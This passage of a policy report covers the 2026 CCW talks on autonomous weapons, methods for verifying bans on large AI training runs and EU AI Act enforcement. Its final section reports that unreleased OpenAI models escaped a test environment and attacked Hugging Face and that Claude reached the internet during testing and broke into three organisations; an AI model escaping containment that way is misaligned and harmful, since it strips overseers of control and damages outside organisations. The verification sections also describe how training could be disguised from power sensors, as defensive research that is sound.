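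The Future of Life Institute (2024) replies that a system that gets better at telling people apart also becomes a better tool for genocide and targeted killing. Precision protects civilians only if the people giving the orders want to protect them. Another reply is that accuracy and autonomy are separate abilities. An army could use the same cameras and guidance to help a human operator aim, and leave the decision to the operator. Defenders of autonomous weapons still have a point about situations in which the operator cannot stay connected or react in time, which are also the situations in which armies most want autonomy.

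Nobody has published good evidence on whether autonomous weapons kill more or fewer civilians than people do in comparable attacks. Any comparison would also have to include the number of attacks. A weapon that halved civilian deaths per attack would still increase the total if it were so cheap that armies launched three times as many attacks.

### The conference of November 2026

The expert group's mandate ended in 2026, and the CCW's Seventh Review Conference had to decide what would follow. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding treaty by the end of the year. SIPRI (2025) had called the end of 2026 a critical juncture and warned that progress would take more political will than states had shown.

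*Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* (Le Poidevin, 2026) reported that on 4 September, at the expert group's last session, diplomats feared there would be no agreement. The group did adopt its report by consensus that day, according to a United Nations transcript of in den Bosch's later remarks to a preparatory meeting. But *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (The Express Tribune, 2026) reports that Stop Killer Robots accused the United States, Russia and their allies of trying to weaken the text. One person familiar with the talks told the Washington Post that it was "death by a thousand paper cuts".

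In October, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed a mandate to negotiate a new protocol. They proposed 25 days of negotiations in 2027, with a draft protocol ready that year (Løvold, 2026, *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*). Elmer Schialer, a Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the relevant committee, then proposed a slower schedule, with 15 days of talks in each of 2027 and 2028 (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). Løvold works for Lex International, a group that favours a treaty.

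The conference opened in Geneva on Monday 16 November, and Russia immediately blocked the agenda. According to Løvold (2026), in *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty*, diplomats had expected Russia to object to the custom of letting observers such as the European Union speak. The dispute took time from a meeting that was supposed to last only five days.

A clear majority still supported Schialer's proposal early in the week, and a dozen states wanted the faster timetable. By midweek, Stop Killer Robots had counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. The group's *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gave the figure in its headline without mentioning that some of those states were only open to negotiations.

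None of this could overcome the consensus rule. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, follows the text through the last two days:

| When | What the draft told the expert group to do |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | The same, but with "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol" |
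| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mostly to specify and codify existing law |
| Friday night | Negotiate an instrument with binding and non-binding elements |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

Russia reportedly objected to the terms "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". Its chief delegate reportedly told colleagues that Moscow had given no instructions to accept negotiations of any kind. Supporters of a treaty made repeated concessions to keep Russia and the United States on board. They eventually secured a mandate for 2027 and 2028, and the parties postponed deciding whether the result will be legally binding until the drafting is finished.

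The Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni, who presided over the conference, defended the result as a "significant step forward" after more than ten years of discussion. He and the Swiss foreign ministry pointed out that the consensus rule had made an immediate treaty mandate impossible. In a press release partly reproduced in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026), the ministry said that states had agreed to begin drafting an instrument to regulate the use of these weapons. The ICRC regretted that the conference had failed to agree on "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate", and Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute called the result "an empty agreement". In the news coverage, Geo News' *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) led with the goal of regulation, while ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots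 agree to more talks* (2026) emphasised the lack of a firm commitment.

The Swiss have a reasonable case that the new mandate is better than the 2023 one, because the parties have now asked for an instrument rather than only "elements" of one. The change of verb may also matter less than it first seemed. In 2019 the General Assembly adopted a Russian proposal for a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and that committee produced a binding treaty in 2024.

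But the cybercrime committee knew from the start that it was writing a convention, and it could vote if consensus failed. The weapons group has neither advantage. Russia or the United States can block the text during drafting and again when the parties decide on its legal status. Neither has given any sign of wanting a binding result. Unless that changes, the group will probably end 2028 with voluntary principles or nothing.

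### Weapons already on the battlefield

Armies have begun to use autonomous weapons while diplomats discuss them. In 2021 a UN panel of experts reported that forces allied with Libya's government had used Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones against retreating soldiers in 2020. According to the panel, the drones' operators had programmed them to attack without a data link. The panel did not establish whether any drone had chosen its own target or killed anyone.

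The evidence from Ukraine is more recent. Løvold cites a New York Times report from August 2026 on civilian deaths linked to autonomous weapons there, and Human Rights Watch refers to a growing number of reports of battlefield use. It is unclear what share of the drones in Ukraine operate autonomously, because both armies keep such details secret and manufacturers tend to exaggerate what their products can do.

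Jamming gives armies a clear reason to use autonomous weapons. A remotely piloted drone depends on a radio link, and both sides jam each other's signals. Once software can recognise a vehicle and steer towards it, the drone can finish its attack after losing contact with the pilot. Each improvement in jamming therefore makes autonomy more valuable, even to armies that don't want autonomous weapons for their own sake. An army could instead connect the drone to its pilot by a long fibre-optic cable, which can't be jammed, but the cable limits the drone's range and can snag or break.

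This hurts the prospects for a treaty because it raises the military value of the weapons, the condition that mattered most in earlier bans. Lamberth and Scharre also note that states find it easier to ban weapons their armies do not yet rely on, and that opportunity is passing. An army that has lost soldiers to an autonomous drone will want its own, so an arms race can start even between states that would both have preferred a ban.

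Battlefield use can also build support for a ban. The 1925 ban on using poison gas followed a war in which gas injured about a million people, and the campaign against mines grew out of the casualties they had caused. If autonomous weapons kill civilians in ways that shock the public, more governments may decide that the weapons are horrible enough to give up. Such a shift would probably help a ban most after the war in Ukraine ends, when the armies involved need the weapons less urgently.

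### Why a ban would be hard to check

Suppose a pilot sees a tank through a drone's camera and marks it as the target. The radio link fails, and the drone follows the tank for the last few hundred metres and hits it. A human chose the target, so this is not an autonomous weapon under the usual definition. Now suppose the tank disappears behind a building and the software picks another vehicle nearby. The drone has selected a target by itself. The hardware is the same in both cases, and the difference may be a few lines of code or one menu setting.

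An inspector could not tell from the outside which version the drone was. Even if the army let the inspector read the software, it could install a different version the next day. Lamberth and Scharre point out that installing new software is much faster than building another missile or enrichment plant. The inspection might also show a rival how to defeat the drone, which gives the army a legitimate reason to refuse.

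The treaties on mines and cluster munitions work without formal inspections. Their members report and destroy the weapons they hold, and a member that secretly kept a large stock would have to store it somewhere. Under a ban on autonomy, an army would have no comparable stock to destroy. It could keep all its drones, promise to use them only under human control, and break that promise with a software update on the first day of a war.

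False suspicion might damage a treaty as much as cheating. If a drone hits its target after its radio link has failed, the army under attack cannot easily tell whether the pilot chose the target in advance or the software did. It may decide that the enemy has broken the treaty and stop complying too, much as the accidental bombing of London in 1940 ended the restraint on bombing cities.

States could avoid the problem by banning something that inspectors can see. Lamberth and Scharre suggest that countries worried about swarms of small drones that hunt people could prohibit all small armed drones, whether or not a human controls them. The Cold War treaties used the same method when they limited whole classes of missiles, whether or not they carried nuclear warheads. This makes the line much clearer, but it also requires states to give up far more military capability. Small piloted drones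 have become some of the most important weapons in Ukraine, and it is hard to imagine either army abandoning them.

### A treaty outside the CCW

Governments that want binding rules can pursue them without waiting for Russia and the United States. Under Article 8 of the CCW, any party can propose a new protocol in writing, and the UN must call a conference open to all states if a majority of the parties agree. Stop Killer Robots puts that majority at 65 states. The 70 parties that supported negotiations in September would have been enough, though a government that backs negotiations in principle may still hesitate to defy Washington.

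Article 8 also requires such a conference to adopt new protocols in the same manner as the convention itself, which states adopted by consensus in 1980. The objectors could therefore attend and claim their veto again.

A separate treaty would avoid the CCW's consensus rule. Canada started talks on a mine ban outside the CCW in 1996, after the convention had produced only restrictions, and governments signed a total ban 14 months later. Norway did much the same for cluster munitions, which led to a treaty in 2008. Supporters could also go to the UN General Assembly, where a majority can start negotiations. The 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons began that way, but no state that has nuclear weapons has joined it.

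A treaty can influence the main military powers even if they do not join it. The United States never joined the mine treaty, but for many years it mostly followed its terms outside the Korean peninsula. The legal trade in mines almost disappeared. The last American maker of cluster bombs stopped producing them in 2016, although the United States had not joined the treaty banning them. Buyers, banks and allies can make a weapon awkward to produce even where it is legal. Lamberth and Scharre add that one ban can prepare the way for another, as the mine treaty probably did for the one on cluster munitions.

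The treaties banning cluster munitions and anti-personnel mines have had the least influence when armies wanted the weapons most. The United States sent cluster munitions to Ukraine in 2023 and anti-personnel mines in 2024, and Lithuania left the cluster munitions treaty in 2025. The methods used in these treaties would work less well against autonomous weapons, which are more useful than mines to a major army and use parts from ordinary commercial suppliers. Refusing to buy or finance a weapon is also less effective when the weapon is mostly software that an army can write for itself.

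A separate treaty would therefore do little for soldiers and civilians in Ukraine, and countries bordering Russia would have strong reasons not to join. It could do more to keep autonomous weapons out of smaller wars and away from police forces, especially if countries that export drones joined. It would probably work best as a ban on weapons designed to target people, because these arouse the most horror and a navy could accept the ban while keeping its missile defences. Even preparing a separate treaty might improve what the CCW produces by 2028, since Russia has no reason to make concessions in Geneva if the only alternative to its terms is another two years of talks.

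## How violations could be detected

An inspector could take apart a military drone and still not know whether it complies with a treaty, because the illegal part may be a few lines of code. Other AI bans are easier to check, to a degree that depends on whether they cover a use, a product or a training project.

### Uses, products and training projects

Somebody usually has to notice a banned use and report it. A company that runs a model on its own servers can search its records for forbidden requests, but no company has such records when people download a model and run it at home. Victims can complain only if they know what happened. A woman may find a fake nude picture of herself, but a worker may never learn that his employer uses software to judge his mood. The public heard about Israel's Lavender system because officers talked to journalists. Enforcing a use ban therefore depends on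 complaints, leaks and a legal right to see records, and a foreign government has little access to any of these.

A banned product is easier to find because customers must be able to find it too. A regulator can test the product as an ordinary customer would, as the European watchdog did with image tools on Hugging Face. This works less well if the seller deals only with a few chosen customers.

A banned training project has no customers, and no victims until the model is finished. By then someone may have copied the weights. Inspectors therefore have to look for the resources the project uses, mainly chips, electricity and skilled workers' time.

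### Does AI development leave a trace?

Koonin thinks inspectors would find nothing to look for. He says nobody could tell his example, a model with 70 billion weights trained on a rented cluster, apart from a weather forecast. Whether he is right depends mostly on the size of the training run, and the size is easy to calculate:

number of chips = total FLOP ÷ (useful FLOP per second per chip × seconds of training)

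An Nvidia H100 chip running at 40 percent of its peak speed does about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, or 3.1 × 10²¹ FLOP over 90 days. The largest training runs probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025. A run ten times that level, 10²⁷ FLOP, would need about 320,000 of these chips for 90 days. If each chip draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the servers and cooling, the site would need about 450 megawatts, as much as roughly 400,000 American homes.

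The last column gives the number of chips for Nvidia's newer GB200 systems. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) lists a rack of 72 of these chips at 1.62 × 10¹⁷ operations a second, or 2.25 × 10¹⁵ per chip. The table again assumes that 40 percent of this capacity is useful.

| Training run (FLOP) | H100s needed for 90 days | Electricity for the H100s | GB200 chips needed for 90 days |
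|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁷ | 320,000 | 450 MW | 140,000 |
| 10²⁶ | 32,000 | 45 MW | 14,000 |
| 10²⁵ | 3,200 | 4.5 MW | 1,400 |
| 10²⁴ | 320 | 0.45 MW | 140 |

The electricity figures may be slightly high. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) puts a site with 5,000 H100s at about 6 megawatts, or 1.2 kilowatts per chip. It also cites an estimate that the work chips do per watt grows by a factor of about 1.6 each year. At that rate, the run that needs 450 megawatts on H100s would need about 175 megawatts on chips two years newer, which is still very hard to hide.

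According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), satellites can reliably find data centres above about 10 megawatts by their cooling equipment. A building with 10,000 H100s needs cooling towers or large water chillers, which look odd on a building that may cover only 2,000 square metres. A building with 1,000 chips can use the same air-cooled equipment as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre shipping container. In one test the paper cites, a program that searched satellite images recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones, but the sample was tiny.

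The number of places to search grows quickly as the sites get smaller. A 2023 estimate put the number of data centres above 10 megawatts at between 335 and 1,325 worldwide, which is probably an undercount but still few enough for inspectors to visit. The same estimate put the number above 0.1 megawatts at 10,000 to 30,000, and millions of ordinary businesses use at least as much electricity as a 0.1-megawatt data centre. Electricity bills alone aren't enough to identify even large data centres, because aluminium smelters and cryptocurrency mines also draw a lot of power day and night.

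Koonin's argument holds for small projects but not for the largest ones. Training his model with 70 billion weights on 1.4 trillion tokens would take about 190 H100s for 90 days and draw a quarter of a megawatt, so satellites would not detect it.

But renting the cluster would make this project easier to detect, at least for a government that can question the cloud company. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, points out that cloud companies already keep billing records of which chips each customer uses, for how long, and how much data moves between them. Researchers have used such records to recognise AI training with 95 percent accuracy, though the customers were not trying to hide it. A project is hardest to find when the developer owns a modest number of chips and has a government's protection.

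### Hidden sites and missing chips

The 10-megawatt figure applies only if nobody is trying to hide a site. If a state were, Koopmanschap and Barten think inspectors could not rule out a secret site with the equivalent of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, although 100,000 would be difficult to conceal. A site of that size could do between 3 × 10²⁵ and 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days. The higher figure is in the range of the largest runs of 2025, and even the lower one is 30 times the limit in the MIRI draft treaty, so satellites are a poor basis for a treaty with a low limit.

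Scher and Thiergart would rather track AI chips than search for data centres. Most data centres contain no AI chips, and some run classified government networks, which no government wants foreigners to visit. Fewer than 20 factories make the advanced chips, so inspectors could count new chips as they leave the factory and follow them to a registered data centre. A chip register would also help detect projects that use many small sites, since it covers the chips wherever they are.

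The difficulty is tracking chips that companies have already sold. Koopmanschap and Barten cite the research group Epoch AI, which counts 20.2 million AI chips worldwide. Epoch has linked 15.7 million to the companies that own them and attributes another 1.1 million to owners in China. The remaining 3.4 million or so belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. The large data centres Epoch has identified hold only about 15 percent of the total. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that a more thorough search would leave roughly a million chips unaccounted for.

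That million gives a rough idea of what a treaty would have to deal with at the start, but it is not an estimate of smuggling. Many of the chips are probably in legal use by companies that no researcher has looked into, and a smuggled chip may still be on record under its first buyer's name. A million H100s could do about 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 90 days. It is very unlikely that one state could collect them all, but a few percent of them would be enough to break a low limit.

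If inspectors controlled every new chip, the search for hidden ones would get easier over time, because old chips fail and become outdated. Inspectors would have to keep searching for as long as new chips escaped their control.

### What inspectors could check, and how soon

Two reports from researchers who favour verification give the most complete lists of methods. One, by Scher and Thiergart of MIRI, estimates how long each method would take to develop. The other, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), describes six "layers", each meant to give largely independent evidence that a state is complying. Three rely on equipment: security features inside chips, devices that read the traffic between chips, and sensors that measure things such as power use. The other three rely on people, through whistleblowing, interviews with staff, and spying.

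The table combines the two lists and adds more recent estimates. All the dates assume that governments want the system and pay for it.

| Check | What it would reveal | How soon | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip register | Who owns how many chips, and where | Within a year | Chips that nobody declares |
| Inspections and cameras | Whether the declared chips are still there | Within one to two years | What the chips are computing |
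| Location signals from chips | Roughly where each chip is | Two to four years | Chips that stay offline or send false signals |
| Security features inside chips | What each chip has computed | Five to eight years for wide use | Older chips, and flaws that a manufacturer has planted |
| Network taps | Whether the traffic matches the declared work | Designs, but no proven device | Sites that have no taps |
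| Power sensors | Whether the chips are training a model | Bench tests and simulations so far | How much computing took place |
| Re-running declared work | Whether the declared work really happened | Years, because it needs a data centre that both sides trust | Work that nobody declared |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Secret sites and false declarations | Almost immediately | Small and loyal teams |
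| Satellites and spying | Large undeclared sites | Already in use | Small or well-hidden sites |

The simplest system would need no new technology. Each country would declare its AI chips, and inspectors would check the serial numbers of a random sample and install cameras to check that nobody moves them. Arms control treaties between the United States and Russia have used similar monitoring at the gates of missile factories. Inspections and cameras would show where the chips are but not what they are used for.

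Remote location checks could replace some of the visits. Servers in known places send a chip a message and time its reply. Signals cannot travel faster than light, so a quick reply shows that the chip is nearby. The chip signs its reply with a secret key, but anyone who extracted that key could make another machine answer in the chip's place. Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips could protect their keys from a major intelligence service.

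To find out what the chips have computed, inspectors could ask the operator to declare every job, then check that the jobs add up to the total hours the chips were running. They could also repeat a sample of the jobs in a data centre that both sides trust and see whether the results match. The declarations would have to cover nearly all of the chips' time. A site with 10,000 H100s has 21.6 million chip-hours in 90 days, and a run of 10²⁴ FLOP needs about 700,000 of them, or 3 percent. Inspectors who could account for 95 percent of the site's time would still not know whether it had broken the MIRI limit.

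Security features inside the chips could eventually do this accounting automatically. Ansari examined 20 hardware methods and found that the ones a treaty would need most are the least developed. He cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to 4 years to develop them, and that it would take about 4 more years for enough chips to have them. A programme that started now would finish between 2032 and 2034. Scher and Thiergart think that a separate security processor, sealed in a tamper-proof box with an existing chip, could be ready in one to three years. With either approach, each government would have to believe that the other had not planted a flaw in the design.

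Methods that rely on people could start soonest and, apart from satellites, are the only ones listed that can reveal an undeclared site. A large training project needs engineers, builders, electricians and accountants, any of whom might disclose it. Baker and colleagues warn that this depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are. It also depends on whether a whistleblower can leave the country. Scher and Thiergart suggest keeping track of the hundreds or thousands of experts who could run such a project, which would be effective but would intrude on their privacy.

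Today's laws use hardly any of these methods. The EU and the United States under Biden's 2023 order both set thresholds for training compute, but Ansari notes that neither created an independent technical way to check the figures companies report.

### Tests of power sensors in 2026

Training differs from other computing work in how it uses electricity. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current sensor around the power cables of a single H200 chip. They recorded 17 AI models, in training and in use, and 25 kinds of non-AI computing. Their software distinguished training, use and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy, including on models that were new to it. Koonin's comparison with a weather forecast therefore holds only for an observer outside the building.

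They also tried to disguise training as ordinary use. After learning from other disguises, their software caught three of the four new ones at least 99 percent of the time. It caught the fourth 48 to 88 percent of the time, and at least 98 percent after they added a rule designed for it. The disguises slowed training by 28 to 69 percent. Sensors built into the chip do about as well when the operator is honest, but their readings pass through software that the operator controls, so a dishonest operator could falsify them.

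A detector that looks for known disguises may miss a new one. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) describes a detector that needs no examples of cheating. It was built from recordings of a chip's current during permitted work, and it raises an alarm when the current looks different. On the test day, it caught all 188 episodes of hidden training, typically within 3 seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

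The weak point is the first recording. If the operator secretly trains a model while the inspector is recording, the software learns to treat training as normal and then silently fails to detect it. Kimpson found that a small amount of training was enough to cause this. An inspector can test the system by openly running training to see if the alarm goes off, but this doesn't always expose the problem. So the inspector has to be sure what the chip is doing during the recording, which probably means reading the operator's code.

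Both tests used one chip, and a treaty would have to cover hundreds of thousands. One false alarm in 8.8 hours is too little data to estimate a rate reliably, but at that rate a site with 10,000 chips would produce about 27,000 false alarms a day. Inspectors would need a much stricter rule for raising an alarm, or a way to watch the whole site at once.

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, studied whether AI training can be detected from a datacentre's power use. When thousands of chips train one model, they alternate between calculating and exchanging results, so the whole site's power use rises and falls about once a second. A meter on the main cable could pick this up with only two readings a second. In simulations, their method recognised at least 96 percent of undisguised training, with false alarms 1 percent of the time. The best disguise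 they found hid training in up to 73 percent of five-minute observations, but over a full day the method still detected at least 87 percent of the disguised runs.

In small experiments, that disguise also meant the developer needed 93 to 267 percent more computing to train an equally good model. At the site with 10,000 chips, a hidden run of 10²⁴ FLOP would then take up 6 to 12 percent of the chips' time instead of 3, making it harder to leave out of the accounts. The meter and the accounts together are therefore a much stronger check than either alone.

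These results are encouraging, but they come from a computer model of a data centre. The meter also reacts to non-training loads that have a similar rhythm. Even at the 0.1 percent false-alarm rate used in the full-day test, inspectors for a treaty covering 1,000 sites would have to investigate one false alarm a day on average.

The same researchers got a much less encouraging result when they asked how much computing took place instead of what kind. The energy a chip uses per operation varies with the type of arithmetic, the data and the chip's settings, all of which the operator controls, so a large amount of efficient computing can use the same energy as a small amount of wasteful computing. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) measured this on Nvidia's older A100 chips. From the power readings alone, an inspector could not rule out hidden work equal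 to 116 percent of the machine's declared capacity. The figure can exceed 100 percent because the chip does some kinds of arithmetic faster than others. That figure is a worst case, but the researchers also found a way to hide at least 41 percent.

When the inspector could repeat the declared work under known conditions and the other restrictions considered were in place, the share of computation that could go undetected fell to at most 5.9 percent. That is a large improvement, but 5.9 percent of what 10,000 H100s can do in 90 days is still more than 10²⁴ FLOP, if the figure carries over to newer chips. Power meters could therefore support a treaty limit around 10²⁶ or 10²⁷ FLOP much better than one of 10²⁴.

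### How several weak checks add up

Several weak checks can together make detection likely. Suppose a state starts a secret project and each of four checks has a 30 percent chance of exposing it. If the checks are independent, the chance that all four fail is 0.7⁴, or about 24 percent, so the chance of detection is about 76 percent. A government facing that risk may decide not to start the project.

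One good hiding place can defeat several checks, so real checks are not independent. A project on a closed military base is out of inspectors' sight, its staff are under military discipline, and its purchases don't appear in public records. Suppose half of all secret projects are well hidden, so that each check has only a 5 percent chance of exposing any one of them, and half are badly hidden, so that the chance is 55 percent. The average chance per check is still 30 percent, but four checks together would expose only 19 percent of the well-hidden projects and 96 percent of the badly hidden ones, or about 57 percent overall. Capable governments would run most of the projects that escaped detection, and those are the most important ones to detect under a treaty.

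Checks work better together when they fail for different reasons. Satellite imagery and electricity monitoring both miss small sites, so the second adds little to the first. Satellite imagery is better paired with information from defecting engineers, who could reveal a site too small for the imagery to identify.

More checks also mean more false alarms. If each of four independent checks wrongly flags an honest country 5 percent of the time, at least one will do so about 19 percent of the time. An alarm should therefore lead to a closer look rather than a public accusation.

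### What would make detection harder

More efficient training is the most serious long-term problem for detection. If the compute needed for a given capability halves every 8 months, and chips do 1.6 times as much work per watt each year, the power needed falls by a factof about 4.5 a year. A capability that takes a 450-megawatt site to train today would, in about two and a half years, take less than the 10 megawatts that satellites can reliably detect. Security features inside chips could not be in wide use until well after that, even if companies started work on them now.

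This matters less if a ban is meant to stop anyone from getting ahead of everyone else. Scher and Thiergart note that better methods also help developers with many chips, so the most capable model will probably still come from a very large site. That does not make it easier to detect violations of a ban on a fixed ability, such as designing a pathogen.

Developers can also train one model across several sites, which makes each site smaller. Rahman finds that this seriously weakens any system that watches only for large sites, but that chip registers, whistleblowers, surprise inspections and ordinary intelligence work could together make such projects detectable again. The largest published multi-site run used 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, under half the MIRI limit, so it is uncertain how well the method works for frontier models. Training across sites also takes more chips in total and involves more people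 who might reveal the project.

Someone who steals or downloads the weights of a finished model doesn't have to train one, so they don't need a large site or months of work. A small model can run on a laptop, and it would be impossible to monitor every laptop. Scher and Thiergart suggest keeping the weights of dangerous models in a few very secure, closely monitored data centres. This has to begin before anyone copies the weights, and they think security good enough to stop the most capable states could take many years to build.

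### When inspection reveals too much

The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman describe a general trade-off in arms control between verifying that a country is complying and protecting that country's security. A country willing to obey a treaty may still refuse to let a rival inspect it, because the rival would learn things useful in a war or a race.

This problem is severe for AI. To confirm that a data centre is only answering customers' questions, an inspector might have to read code that contains a company's most valuable methods. Scher and Thiergart compare the sensitivity of this code, in a world where governments run AI projects, to that of the location of nuclear weapons. Even a simple register of chips would show a rival how much computing power a country has and which buildings to bomb. But if inspectors see too little, they can't reassure other countries that the treaty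 is being followed.

An inspector could check a declared job without seeing the model. The operator would send the job to a data centre that both sides trust, where machines would repeat it, compare the results and report only whether they match. In principle this removes most of the trade-off between verification and secrecy, but the two governments would have to trust the same chips, and an American company designs most of the best ones. Scher and Thiergart think it could take years of joint work to satisfy both sides that nobody has planted a flaw.

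Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose a device that avoids some of this. It sits on the cables connecting a data centre to the outside world and computes a hash of everything that passes through. A hash is a short code that is always the same for the same data, but nobody can work out the data from it. The operator keeps the data and the inspector gets only the hashes.

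Later, the inspector can pick some of the hashes at random and demand the data behind them, which the operator sends to a secure facility for checking. If the operator has changed the data, its hash will not match. The sample can be fairly small. If one record in a thousand is false, checking 3,200 records at random will find at least one false record 96 percent of the time.

The operator also has to be sure that the device isn't secretly sending the inspector more than hashes. Cankaya and colleagues would split the light in the outgoing optical fibre, so that the operator receives a copy of everything the inspector does. Neither side would then have to trust a processor that the other supplied. They expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months. So far the device is only a design. It would make it hard to get a finished model out through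 the cables, but it would not stop a forbidden training run inside the data centre.

Another method is to limit how fast groups of chips can communicate. An operator could divide its chips into groups of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. The outside connections would be fast enough for answering questions in text but too slow for several groups to train a large model together. Inspectors could check the cables and install cameras without reading any code. Scher and Thiergart consider this one of the best options if a treaty comes soon. However, it would also interfere with legal work on images and video, and better training methods might get around the limit by needing less communication.

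A sensitive power sensor may reveal more than intended. Gargiulo and Kulp point out that other researchers have used similar physical measurements to work out a model's structure and even its weights. A meter that takes infrequent readings from a building's main cable probably reveals much less than a sensor on each chip. The best instrument for a treaty may therefore be one that is only just sensitive enough to detect training.

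Companies face a milder version of the same trade-off. Leicht and Singer explain that the independent evaluators Amodei wants to place inside AI companies could see internal models, records and messages. An American company might give that access to evaluators it trusts, but would hardly give it to Chinese officials. Nearly 1,400 employees of frontier companies have signed a statement asking for the tools needed to control the pace of automated AI development. Singer thinks such tools are essential where there is little trust, but calls the science of verification "nascent".

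If governments needed certainty before better verification tools were ready, they could switch the AI chips off. A chip without power can't train anything, and an inspector can confirm that it is off without learning any secrets. The owner would lose the use of the chips in the meantime, even for work that no treaty forbids.

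## How a ban could be enforced on companies and on other states

A government that detects a violation at home can use its courts, police and regulators against the company responsible, but it can only use pressure, bargaining and force against another state.

### Fines under the EU's list of bans

The EU has set the clearest penalties. A company that breaks one of its bans on AI practices risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7 percent of its annual worldwide sales, whichever is higher. Jarovsky gives the same maximum for the new ban on nudification. For most other breaches of the AI Act, the limit is €15 million or 3 percent. Bureau of AI's *EU AI Act Fines* notes that these are maximums. When setting a fine, an authority has to consider how much harm the company caused, whether it acted deliberately and whether it reported itself.

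By early December 2026 there was no public report of any fine for a prohibited practice, but this is weak evidence about whether companies obey the bans. Sources disagree about when authorities could first have imposed a fine. Most of the penalty rules took effect on 2 August 2025, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *Latest wave of obligations under the EU AI Act take effect* (2025), and Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* treats the bans as enforceable from that day. But the European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) gives the date as 2 August 2026, and adds that in May member states were still choosing the authorities responsible. On the Commission's reading, the bans applied for 18 months before anyone could enforce them. Member states report their fines to the Commission only once a year, so a small fine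 could go unnoticed for a while.

Most member states the Commission consulted for its report saw no need to change the list, largely because they had no experience of enforcing it. One suggested banning AI systems intended to develop or distribute malware. The Commission thought other EU laws already covered the danger, but promised to keep monitoring it.

Whether a fine deters a company depends on the size of the fine, the chance of having to pay it, and the profit from breaking the rule. For a company with yearly sales of €40 billion, a fine of 3 percent of sales would be €1.2 billion. If the company sees a one in four chance of paying it, the expected cost is €300 million. Breaking the rule would still be profitable if it earned the company more than that, for instance by getting a model to customers some months before a competitor.

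For small companies, the limit is the lower of the two figures. A start-up that earns €1 million a year from an app that makes fake nude images of strangers would face a fine of at most €70,000. Against such a business, the authorities would have to rely on taking the app off the market.

### Recalls, licences and prison

Losing a market usually costs a company more than a fine. If the company with €40 billion in sales earned a fifth of it in the EU, withdrawing would cost it €8 billion a year in sales. It is unclear how far the EU can go in ordering a withdrawal. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) lists a power to request, in serious cases, that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer quoted by MLex (2026), says that the Commission's AI Office cannot restrict models and that fines are its strongest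 measure. This disagreement may matter less than it appears to, because the office would enforce such a request mainly through fines. The United States had an easier task with its June order on Mythos-class models, because the developer was American.

To impose a fine, the government has to find a breach and prove it. A licensing law instead requires a company to get permission before it starts, and working without permission is an offence even if the model turns out to be harmless. That suits a development ban, since the damage may be irreversible by the time anyone can prove it. Licensing delays every project that follows the law, however, and the regulator needs staff who can judge the applications. China's ethics committees come closest to such a system.

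The United States would need a new law. Brookings' *The problems with a moratorium on training large AI systems*, a reply to the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause, found no federal or state body with clear authority to halt training. It predicted an immediate court challenge, partly because a company could argue that the constitutional right to free speech protects training on lawfully obtained data. It also argued that the government would have to rely on companies to certify their own compliance, since nobody could detect a violation without a whistleblower. Chip registers and power sensors make that last point less convincing for the largest training runs, but the legal objections still apply.

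A rich company can treat a fine as a business expense and pass it on to its customers, but criminal law can send individual engineers to prison. None of the six governments compared earlier makes it a crime to train a general-purpose model, so the nearest precedent is the case of He Jiankui, whom a Chinese court jailed only after the gene-edited babies were born. A criminal conviction also requires a precise definition of the offence and strong proof. People would have a reason to hide an accidental breach if it could send them to prison, so a law of this kind should protect employees who report one quickly.

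### The EU's inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

A hard early test of the AI Act concerns models that were not on sale. In July OpenAI disclosed that unreleased models had left a test environment and attacked Hugging Face. Anthropic disclosed that Claude had reached the internet during testing and broken into three organisations. In August the Commission sent questions to more than 30 AI companies. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) calls this the Commission's first regulatory move under the act. OpenAI and Anthropic had also handed over documents voluntarily. According to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), the AI Office found these insufficient and demanded more. Its questions to leading developers include whether their models run in environments the models cannot escape.

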